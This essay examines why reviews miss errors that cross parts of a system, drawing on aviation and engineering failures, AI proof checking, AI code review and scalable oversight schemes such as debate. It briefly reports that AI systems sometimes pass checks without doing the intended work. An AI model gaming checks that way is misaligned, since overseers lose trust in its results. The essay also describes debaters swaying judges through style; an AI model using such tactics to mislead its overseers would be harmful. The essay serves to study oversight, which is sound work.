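Even within the FAA, information did not reach everyone who needed it. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight test staff knew about the low-speed change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training told investigators they did not. The flight test staff could have told them, but the FAA's procedures did not bring the groups together.

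### What delegation had to do with it

The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that held this authority, and the FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and later delegated more. It first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those as well.

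The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately engaged and provides adequate oversight. The FAA did not meet that condition for MCAS, because it knew too little about the function to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Those employees generally had to try to settle a problem inside Boeing before taking it to the FAA.

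This is a fair assessment, since most aviation authorities delegate some of their work. But an authority has to understand a piece of work fairly well to know whether it can safely delegate it. The documents describing MCAS made it look routine, and therefore suitable for delegation.

The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible, but the team already knew about the crashes. If FAA engineers had kept the documents but received the same scattered descriptions, they might have missed the problem too. More staff would have helped most if one of them had been assigned to follow MCAS from the sensor to the pilot.

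### What certification reform has changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command, and to report significant changes to them. The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it can delegate that feature's approval. The law also created integrated project teams, in which FAA specialists from several fields advise on an application together, and gave employees who act for the FAA more protection from interference.

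In 2024, the FAA required large aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, formal programmes for finding and controlling hazards across a company. It also updated its rule on system safety assessments. A working group had recommended changes to that rule in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review later urged the FAA to update it quickly.

These reforms address several of the failures. If the disclosure rules had applied in 2016, the certification engineers should have learned of the extension to low speeds. The integrated teams seem especially useful because they could bring the flight test staff and the certification engineers into the same discussion. It is too early to tell how much the reforms reduce missed errors, since serious design failures are rare and a new airliner takes years to certify.

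### Errors between two organisations

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 even though the interface specification was correct. It required the contractor to report the push from the spacecraft's thrusters in newton-seconds, but the contractor's ground software reported it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force second equals about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. They had planned for the spacecraft to pass about 226 kilometres above Mars, but it passed at about 57, well below the lowest altitude it could survive.

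Anyone who compared the software's output with the interface document could have found this error without understanding navigation. NASA's investigation board found that the project had not adequately checked this ground software. Navigators noticed that the trajectory looked odd, but they raised their concern informally and the project never resolved it. Writing down an interface therefore helps only if somebody tests both sides against it and investigates any mismatch.

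A pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University collapsed onto a road in March 2018, killing six people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the designers had overestimated the strength of a connection near one end and underestimated the load on it. A second engineering firm had reviewed the design, but its reviewer analysed the bridge as it would stand when finished and did not check the connections between its members or its strength at each stage of construction.

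The reviewer's calculations could have been accurate for the finished bridge and still left the public unprotected during construction. The signed review gave others reason to think that someone had checked the design, although it did not cover all the necessary work. Reviewers can reduce this risk by listing, on the same page as their approval, what they did not examine. Whoever commissioned the review then has to assign each item to someone else or explain why it needs no check.

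Engineers and officials had another chance to prevent the deaths when they met on the morning of the collapse to discuss large cracks that had appeared. The NTSB criticised the builder, the designer, the inspection firm, the university and the state transport department for letting work continue above an open road. Several of them could have had the road closed, but nobody did. When several organisations share the authority to stop dangerous work, each may wait for another to act. It would be safer to name one person who must decide, while allowing anyone to stop the work in an emergency.

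### Reviews and tests that worked

Investigators usually study a review after something has gone wrong, so these cases show how reviews can fail but not how often. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years before it reported, and that US airlines had recorded only one passenger death in more than ten years. Certification must deserve some of the credit, but so do maintenance, pilot training and air traffic control, and we can't tell from the record what share of design errors the reviewers found.

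The team also had no concerns about how MCAS worked at high speed when nothing failed, and it judged the MAX's certification for flight in icy conditions acceptable. The same organisations therefore seem to have handled some technical questions well while missing how the sensors, the software and the crew would interact.

Checks of the whole have also found cross-part errors in time. NASA's Cassini spacecraft left for Saturn in 1997 carrying Huygens, a European probe that was to land on Saturn's moon Titan and send its data through Cassini. In 2000, engineers tested the radio link by sending Cassini a signal from Earth that imitated the probe's, including the shift in frequency that the motion of the two craft would cause. Cassini's receiver lost much of the data because its designers had allowed for the effect of the motion on the radio frequency but not on the timing of the data. Mission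 planners changed Cassini's route to reduce the shift, and Huygens landed successfully in 2005.

The engineers found the problem, which earlier reviews and tests had missed, by testing the parts together under realistic conditions. If they had run this test before launch, they could have changed the receiver itself. Such a test can reveal an interaction that nobody thought to write down, but only if it includes the conditions that cause the interaction.

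None of this shows what proportion of cross-part errors large design reviews catch. An organisation could estimate that proportion by planting a few harmless contradictions between documents, counting how many the reviewers report, and removing the rest before anyone builds from the documents.

### Giving someone responsibility for the whole

One overall reviewer, like those Parnas and Weiss used, may be enough for a small design. For a large one, an organiser could assign a reviewer to each function that crosses several parts. A reviewer assigned to MCAS would have followed it from the angle sensor through the software and the stabiliser to the pilot, including the parts Boeing had not changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended something similar when it advised the FAA to reject descriptions scattered across several documents and to require a new hazard analysis for each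 new function.

This person should keep one short description of what the function does, what it depends on and how far it can go. Any change to those limits should reopen the safety assessment, even if it only affects a few numbers in a table. The low-speed version of MCAS was such a change. Its designers added values to a table the software already used, which could look minor to someone reviewing only the code.

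The person also needs some independence from the designers, enough time to read across the parts, and the authority to delay approval. A project manager in this role who also has to meet the delivery date has a strong reason to accept reassuring summaries. An independent safety engineer has less reason to accept them but can still miss an interaction between parts, so the engineer should be able to call in specialists and order tests of the assembled system.

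## Giving part of the checking to machines

An engineer who follows one function through a whole aircraft would have more time for that work if a computer took over the routine checks. Computer checking has advanced furthest in mathematics, where each step of a proof either follows from what came before or doesn't. AI systems now also comment on computer code and journal manuscripts, but the reliability of those comments is much harder to judge.

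### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms or from definitions and theorems the kernel has already accepted. A human referee may accept a step justified only by "it is easy to see that", but in Lean the author has to prove the step or mark the gap with the word "sorry", which triggers a warning.

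The kernel also catches contradictions between distant parts of a proof. If chapter 2 proves a result for positive numbers and chapter 9 applies it to a negative one, the kernel rejects chapter 9. Human reviewers who each checked one chapter could easily miss this.

But the kernel can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. When Lean subtracts one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another, the answer never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who represented income and spending as natural numbers could therefore prove in Lean that income minus spending is never negative for any company. Every step would be valid, but the proof wouldn't show that companies never lose money.

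People still have to compare the formal statement and the definitions behind it with the claim in ordinary language. They are looking for a cross-part error between two documents, which usually takes far less reading than checking the proof itself. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, comes with a warning that Lean has checked the proofs, but people need to verify that the formal statements match the papers, including the statements of any major earlier theorems the proofs rely on.

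In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning to use Lean. Proof checkers are good at catching this kind of error, which a tired referee can easily miss.

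Xena also warns that AI-written Lean code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody has run those tests systematically. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false theorem. AI systems sometimes find ways to pass a check without doing the intended work.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) lists three things an outsider would have to check in the Lean files for another OpenAI result, the September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

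- Does the code compile on a clean system?
- Which axioms and outside files does it depend on?
- Are the formal statements the ones in the official description of the prize problem?

The first two checks are largely mechanical, but the last needs someone who knows the subject. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. Outside mathematicians were still working through the 166-page report later that month, and part of their job was to compare the Lean statement with the mathematical claim.

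### Refereeing a proof that is too long to check

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows why mathematicians wanted proof checkers. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998, Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of text with long computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

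Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty, so he led a project to write out the whole proof in a form that proof-checking software could verify. The team finished in 2014 and published the result in 2017. A computer could complete the check that the referees had run out of time and energy to finish, but preparing the proof for it took more than a decade.

AI has made that preparation much faster. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points in a plane. *Beyond the Library* (June 2026) describes an AI system that turned the argument into 14,831 lines of Lean. This version assumes two earlier theorems, and the researchers compared the statements of both with their sources by hand. Another AI system produced a separate formal version of roughly 33,000 lines, which assumes the same two theorems.

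### Nine mathematicians and a short proof

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart, and believed that the number could grow only very slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit value for ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Although this value is tiny, any fixed value above zero is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

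The problem is from geometry and the solution uses algebraic number theory, so few people could judge all of it. Of the nine mathematicians, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never come across the problem. Timothy Gowers had thought about it but did not know enough number theory to assess the solution in detail. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. The nine don't say who checked what, but they clearly relied on different kinds of expertise.

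They also rewrote the proof. Will Sawin noticed that the model had used several prime numbers where one was enough. Rewriting a proof is a demanding way to review it because nobody can simplify a step without understanding it. The exercises Parnas and Weiss set their reviewers were similar. The final version fits into a few pages, which Victor Wang thought made verification relatively smooth. He also thought participants might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument. A group like this would therefore be a poor model for reviewing hundreds of long papers at once.

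Gowers wrote that if a human had written such a paper and the *Annals of Mathematics* had asked him for a quick opinion on it, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. He could judge its importance but not check its details, so the journal would have needed someone else to look for errors.

Wood was concerned that this success doesn't show how often AI systems have offered wrong proofs, and that it will often be easier for AI to convince people than to produce a correct argument. Proof checkers are a good answer to that. Wood was also concerned that the AI's paper didn't cite closely related earlier work, which proof checkers don't help with.

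The human version and both formal ones depend on the same earlier results from number theory, so an error in one of those results would survive all three checks. The risk is small, because mathematicians have used these results for about sixty years. But an organiser who counts three successful checks should ask whether they share an assumption.

### Checking that the theorem is the one announced

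In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI presented major results in three fields at the same time. *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese press article from DoNews, reports that OpenAI assigned a team of outside experts to each, to understand and verify the proof, explain it to others, check which earlier work it used and decide how to release the material.

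Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, took on the review of the Yang–Mills proof. Lean had already checked the individual steps. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem matched the standard ones, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal account.

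In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues describe the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory the company had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Reviewers who had only rerun the Lean code would have approved the weaker theorem, because its proof was correct.

Like Wood, the committee found that the AI's work did not properly credit the research it was built on. This may be because of how these systems write papers, and it is a good reason for reviewers to assign the search for earlier work to a named person.

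The committee had kept OpenAI's material private while checking it, which caused considerable controversy. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed, with a note of the problems it knew about. Its members still favour a short, fixed delay, so that readers get a proof together with an account of what it establishes. But they don't think the group that applies such a policy should also set it.

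Some readers will accept a proof because a Lean version exists. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent years on a problem in quantum information that OpenAI's AI solved in the summer of 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he presumes that the proof is correct, partly because there is "supposedly a Lean formalization". This is a reasonable first guess for one busy expert, but if every expert makes it, nobody will check that the formal statement matches the claim. Yuen adds that the Lean proof gives him no understanding of why the method works, and that the written version introduces its main idea deep in the paper without explaining it.

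### More code than people can read

Code reviewers rarely have anything as decisive as a proof checker. Automated tests can show that a program gives the right answers in the cases someone thought to test, but most companies have no complete formal statement of what their software should do. An AI code reviewer's assessment may be wrong.

Programmers increasingly need help reviewing code, because AI has greatly increased the amount they have to review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those asked how reviewing had changed since AI-written code arrived, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. Nearly half said that at least half the time they faced a code change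 that was too large, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted.

About 82% of these developers had used AI to review code, and most of those did so at least half the time. But Newman and colleagues examined four measures of AI use, and none was linked to less difficulty in keeping up. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty.

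The survey shows that AI review had not solved the problem at a company where nearly everyone had access to it. It doesn't show that the tools are useless. People with too much to review have the strongest reason to try AI, just as people who take painkillers tend to be in more pain than people who don't. The survey also included few non-users to compare with users.

About 78% of the developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said AI had made it worse. These opinions deserve some caution, since most participants in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues wrongly believed that a file's position did not affect what they found. After relying on AI, nearly half of the developers worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

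54% of respondents said that AI comments on code missed something important at least half the time. Human reviewers would often miss something too, since those in Baum's experiment missed about 65% of the defects in large changes. More worryingly, 35% said that AI comments were inaccurate at least half the time, so somebody has to check them.

AI reviewers may be weakest at finding errors that span several parts of the work. About three in ten developers said that, at least half the time, AI feedback failed to account for unwritten knowledge of the project, or for code and documents outside the change. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but would have disrupted how almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after accepting the change.

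AI has also made authors a less useful source of information about their code. Reviewers used to ask authors why they had written code in a certain way, and 24% now say that at least half the time an author can't explain or justify a change. Some interviewees had relied on an author's reputation to decide how closely to read. They found this much harder when they didn't know whether the author had studied the code at all.

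Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to organisation and workflow had helped most. Developers most often chose having authors review their own code, by hand or with AI, before sending it to anyone else. This resembles the two-stage review that Chauvin and colleagues proposed for medical papers, in which a low-effort check comes before review by scarce experts. The practice is sensible, but the evidence for it is developers' reports of what helped, not a count of defects.

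### Where the extra code goes

Company records also suggest that review has become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared software firms that adopted AI tools at different times. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents increased the lines of code written by 30% and the number of changes submitted for review by 23%. Finished work increased only slightly. That increase could have been due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

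The paper's November version has newer data from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports some of its results:

| After a firm adopted coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Changes submitted for review | +36% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56% |
| Comments per change | +39% |
| Tasks finished | +14% (borderline significant) |

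Almost 80% of these firms had AI code review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to approve code without reading it, and concedes that the data are evidence against this. He now thinks reviewers are catching the extra errors and sending the code back. This is plausible, since more changes needed revision, but bug reports include only errors that somebody noticed after release.

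Some companies let machines approve some code changes. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes a system at Meta that selects changes of low to medium risk, checks them with AI and conventional tools, and sends riskier ones to people. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and over 331,000 of them have gone into Meta's software. These were later reversed about a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

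These rates are impressive but hard to interpret, because Meta chose safer changes for the system. A fair test would randomly send some of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results. Selecting the changes matters as much as reviewing them, because a system that judged risk by the number of lines changed might have automatically approved the low-speed version of MCAS.

Newman's survey, Chen and Stratton's records and Meta's figures all lack a detection rate, because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. A company could estimate its AI reviewer's detection rate by running it on old changes in which developers later found bugs, as long as the AI had not seen the repairs.

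### One AI report and two reviewers

A journal editor can generate an AI report on a manuscript and send it to the reviewers. In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans (2026) uses an economic model to ask who should receive it. If both reviewers see the report, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate the same matters and miss the problems it omits, so the editor may learn less from having two reviewers. Giving the report to only one reviewer can let that reviewer benefit from it while the other reviews the paper independently.

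A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that a manuscript has eight errors the AI did not find. Four concern topics that the AI report discusses, and four concern topics it ignores. A reviewer without the report has a 30% chance of finding any of them. A reviewer with the report understands the discussed topics better and finds 60% of the errors there, but pays less attention to the rest and finds only 10%. If both reviewers have the report, the chance that at least one finds a given error is

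discussed topics: 1 − 0.4² = 84%
ignored topics: 1 − 0.9² = 19%

The same calculation for the other arrangements gives:

| Who gets the report | Discussed topics, out of 4 | Ignored topics, out of 4 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Both reviewers | 3.4 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| One reviewer | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 |

Giving the report to both reviewers is no better than giving it to neither, even though each reviewer who has it finds more errors on average. But the result depends on the numbers. If reviewers with the report found 80% and 20% instead, giving it to both would be slightly better than giving it to one (5.3 errors against 5.2). To choose the best arrangement, an editor needs some idea of how the report changes what reviewers look at.

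Reviewers may also use their own AI tools without telling the editor. Gans argues that if these tools tend to make similar errors, an official AI report can help by giving reviewers less reason to use them. Even a report that arrives after the reviews can affect them, because reviewers who know what it will cover may skip those topics. That could be useful if the AI handles the topics well, much as a reviewer can leave routine calculations to a statistician, but it would be harmful if the AI only appeared to handle them.

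Gans suggests testing the policies by randomly varying who receives the AI report and comparing how much the reviewers disagree. Journals could do this without knowing how good the manuscripts are. But reviewers might disagree less because both had become more accurate or had copied the same mistake. Planting errors in a few manuscripts, including some in topics the AI report ignores, would help show which had happened.

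### Using several AI reviewers

An alternative is to have several AI systems review the same work. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 55% of developers had used or seen repeated AI reviews or several AI agents on one change, and they rated this among the more helpful ways to improve AI comments. Some interviewees noticed that the extra agents or passes sometimes caught the same issues.

Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share many blind spots. Models from different companies may differ more, but they learn from much of the same text and could still miss the same errors. An organisation can test for this by planting errors, as Schneider and colleagues did with their nine student teams. If the models miss many of the same errors, adding a person or a conventional program may help more than adding another model.

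### When AI agents work as a team

Organisations also have AI agents divide a project among themselves and check one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams handle safety as well as a single agent does. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case would be fatal.

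The researchers set two goals that the agents could not both meet. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose between saving money and catching more cases. Sometimes a single agent wrote the whole program. In teams, a manager split the program into eight pieces and gave each to a different agent.

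Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. But in a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

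Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to organise the sepsis teams:

| Arrangement | Effect on the safety gap |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's pieces, or the manager reviews them all | Did not reliably close it |
| The same reviews, with instructions to consider the safety of the whole program | Did not reliably close it |
| A group chat | Helped somewhat with two models |
| Every agent is told it is responsible for overall safety | Did not reliably close it |
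| One agent is the safety lead and may change any part | Often closed it, but unevenly across models |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
| A safety lead and a safety specification | Closed it reliably |

Mutual review failed even though some of the reviewing agents had instructions to consider the whole system. They still reviewed one piece at a time, and approving a piece did not make any of them responsible for the finished program. Making every agent responsible did not reliably help either. Similarly, several of the organisations involved in the Florida bridge collapse could have closed the road, but none did.

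To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another AI model read the records of each run. It checked whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix the harm. All three were less common in Mythos Preview's teams than when it worked alone. Across the models, a single agent's programs caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's did. Once the researchers allowed for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

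This is good but not conclusive evidence that teams did worse largely because nobody took responsibility for the whole. The model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, even though it had to quote evidence for them. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The safety specification seems to have worked differently, by leading agents to make more cautious choices within their own pieces. It did not make them test more or notice more harm. It worked best together with a safety lead, perhaps because the lead looked at how the pieces behaved once assembled.

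The experiments used only Anthropic's models, and they measured which compromise the agents chose, so they don't show how many planted errors a safety lead would find. But the results are consistent with what investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes, that many people had examined parts of MCAS but nobody had assessed all of it. In another set of tasks, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, and the researchers put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, the model that had shown a clear gap, these teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent did.

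## What the evidence means for scalable oversight of AI

The main proposals for scalable oversight divide the job of judging an AI system's work between people and other AI systems. They differ in who reads the whole work, and so in whether anyone is likely to notice an error that spans more than one part.

### One software change under each scheme

Suppose a bank has an AI system rewrite its payment software, and the result is a 5,000-line change that no engineer has time to read. The customer's app sends a payment again if it gets no reply within five seconds. The payment service sometimes takes ten seconds to reply and treats every request as a new payment. Each rule looks sensible alone, but together they sometimes cause the bank to charge a customer twice.

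Factored cognition means breaking a hard question into small, mostly independent ones that people or AI systems can answer without knowing the whole problem. "Is this change safe to release?" might become "Does the app cope with a lost connection?" and "Does the service record every request?" The correct answer to both is yes, but neither answer reveals the double charge. To find it, someone also has to ask what happens when a reply is late, and show one worker the code for both the app and the service.

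Iterated amplification adds training to this. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, describes a person who can't answer a physics question in 15 minutes but can delegate parts of it to 100 assistants, who have 15 minutes each. If every assistant can delegate to 100 more, the person can draw on about 2,500 hours of work. Developers then train a new AI system to produce the group's answer directly, use copies of it as the next round's assistants, and repeat. If nobody in the first round asks about late replies, the new system may learn to approve changes like the bank's.

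Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains AI assistants on easier evaluation tasks and uses them to help people judge harder work. For example, one assistant might summarise a bank's new code for an engineer and another might write tests for it. If the tests cover slow replies, the engineer will probably learn that the code can charge a customer twice. The engineer then gives a verdict, and developers use such verdicts to train more capable systems, which can assist with still harder work.

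In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues also proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a code review in which one system writes the code and the other looks for flaws. For the bank, it might go like this:

1. The critic claims that a slow payment can charge a customer twice.
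2. The author replies that every request carries a number, which lets the service ignore repeats.
3. The critic answers that the version of the service the bank runs doesn't read that number.
4. An engineer looks up the version and finds that the critic is right.

The engineer has settled the dispute by checking one fact.

Partitioned human supervision requires even less of each person. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) base the method on the observation that a specialist who can't identify the right answer can often rule out a wrong one. They suggest debugging as one possible use. If an AI system has to say which of four components caused the bank's wrong charges, the engineer in charge of each component only needs to say whether the fault is in that one. But the app and the service may both be doing what their specifications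 require. All four engineers could then honestly rule out their own component, leaving no answer.

| Scheme | Who could notice the double charge |
|---|---|
| Factored cognition, iterated amplification | Nobody, unless someone asks a question that covers both components |
| Recursive reward modelling | The human judge, if an assistant examines how the components interact |
| Debate | The critic, which can read the whole change and gains by finding a flaw |
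| Partitioned human supervision | Nobody |

Only debate routinely gives a reviewer both the access and the incentive to find errors that span several parts of the work. But its rules don't require the critic to look for them, and a critic that can win with an easier objection has little reason to keep looking. Medical reviewers who had already found enough flaws to reject a paper may have stopped for the same reason.

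### Estimating accuracy from ruled-out answers

Yin and colleagues estimate an AI system's accuracy across many multiple-choice questions from the answers that specialists rule out. For each question, the organiser picks one of the K options at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

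If the specialists make no mistakes, an AI that answers correctly never chooses an option they have ruled out. An AI that answers wrongly chooses it one time in K − 1 on average, because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Let A be the AI's accuracy and q the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option. Then

q = 1 − (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1)

and rearranging this gives the estimator:

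A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the organiser needs more replies. To match the precision of one full answer, the number needed is

1 + (K − 2) ÷ A

This is about 4 with four options and an accuracy of 70%. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71.

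Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts, which the AI had to sort by disease, and on Japanese financial reports, which it had to sort into 16 industries. The table gives the AI's estimated accuracy:

| Test | Full answers only | Ruled-out options only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| Financial reports, 496 | 19.4% | 10.8% | 18.0% |
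| Financial reports, 3,269 | 21.7% | 26.6% | 22.6% |

The estimates agree well for the medical abstracts. For the financial reports, using only the ruled-out options gave unstable results, as the formula predicts when there are many options and the AI is usually wrong.

The researchers generated the replies in these tests from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so no reply ruled out the right option by mistake. The method is very sensitive to such mistakes. If an AI is always right but 5% of the ruled-out options are actually correct, its estimated accuracy falls to 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85% with four options and to 25% with 16. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling biased or mistaken replies, which a real organiser would probably need.

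The researchers also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, though the researchers tried two versions of the signal and reported the better one. The approach looks useful for measuring and improving a system's average performance, but the bank can't use it to judge whether a particular change is safe.

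### Early tests of splitting a question

The first experiments on amplification used puzzles that divide neatly into smaller steps. According to *AGISF Week 4*, Christiano and colleagues (2018) trained systems on five of them, such as finding the shortest path between two points by joining shorter paths. The systems learned only from the small steps, yet did about as well as systems trained on the right answers. The training method can therefore work when someone knows how to combine the pieces, but these experiments don't show that people can divide a messy question this way.

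In 2021, OpenAI applied the idea to books. A language model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until it had one for the whole book. Most of the results were good, but *AGISF Week 4* warns that the method may miss the overall plot. In a murder mystery, for example, a broken watch on page 12 and an alibi on page 300 may each look too trivial to include in a summary, even though together they identify the murderer.

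The non-profit Ought was the main group studying whether people who each see only a small piece of a hard problem can solve it together. The course summary treats the question as open and gives a discouraging example. In 1999, Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of chess players who had help from strong players. One game is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that solving some problems depends more on one person understanding the whole than on how many people work on it.

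### Measuring whether debate helps

A judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever an AI says. If the AI is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, despite providing no oversight. The paper proposes measuring how much better an AI scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and one AI judge, debate gave the truth a larger advantage than the other arrangements tested.

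Experiments on whether debate improves judges' accuracy have had mixed results. Short debates in 2022 did not help human judges answer questions about a text. In later experiments, debate improved accuracy when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but the gain was smaller when the judge could read it too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the earlier gains came from showing judges evidence they lacked rather than helping them check an argument.

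In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose which of two opposing claims was true, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the topic. Some participants instead questioned a single AI that argued for one claim, and others discussed the debate in small groups.

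| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one claim | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate clearly helped, but an individual verdict was still a weak safeguard, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. Voting on separate judgments did better. Discussing the debate after judging it alone hardly changed people's accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after), much as meetings added little to software reviews.

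Readers' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. People who read a debate judged correctly 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so an organiser who used that cutoff would have to send most cases for further review.

AI judges improved less consistently than human judges. When the researchers planted no belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models started with high scores, so they had much less room to improve than the human judges.

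Debaters can also influence a judge through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Tactics such as jargon, extra length and fallacies moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### When a critic is worth having

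Elasky and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In some runs, the judge received input only from the model that produced the answer. In others, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer.

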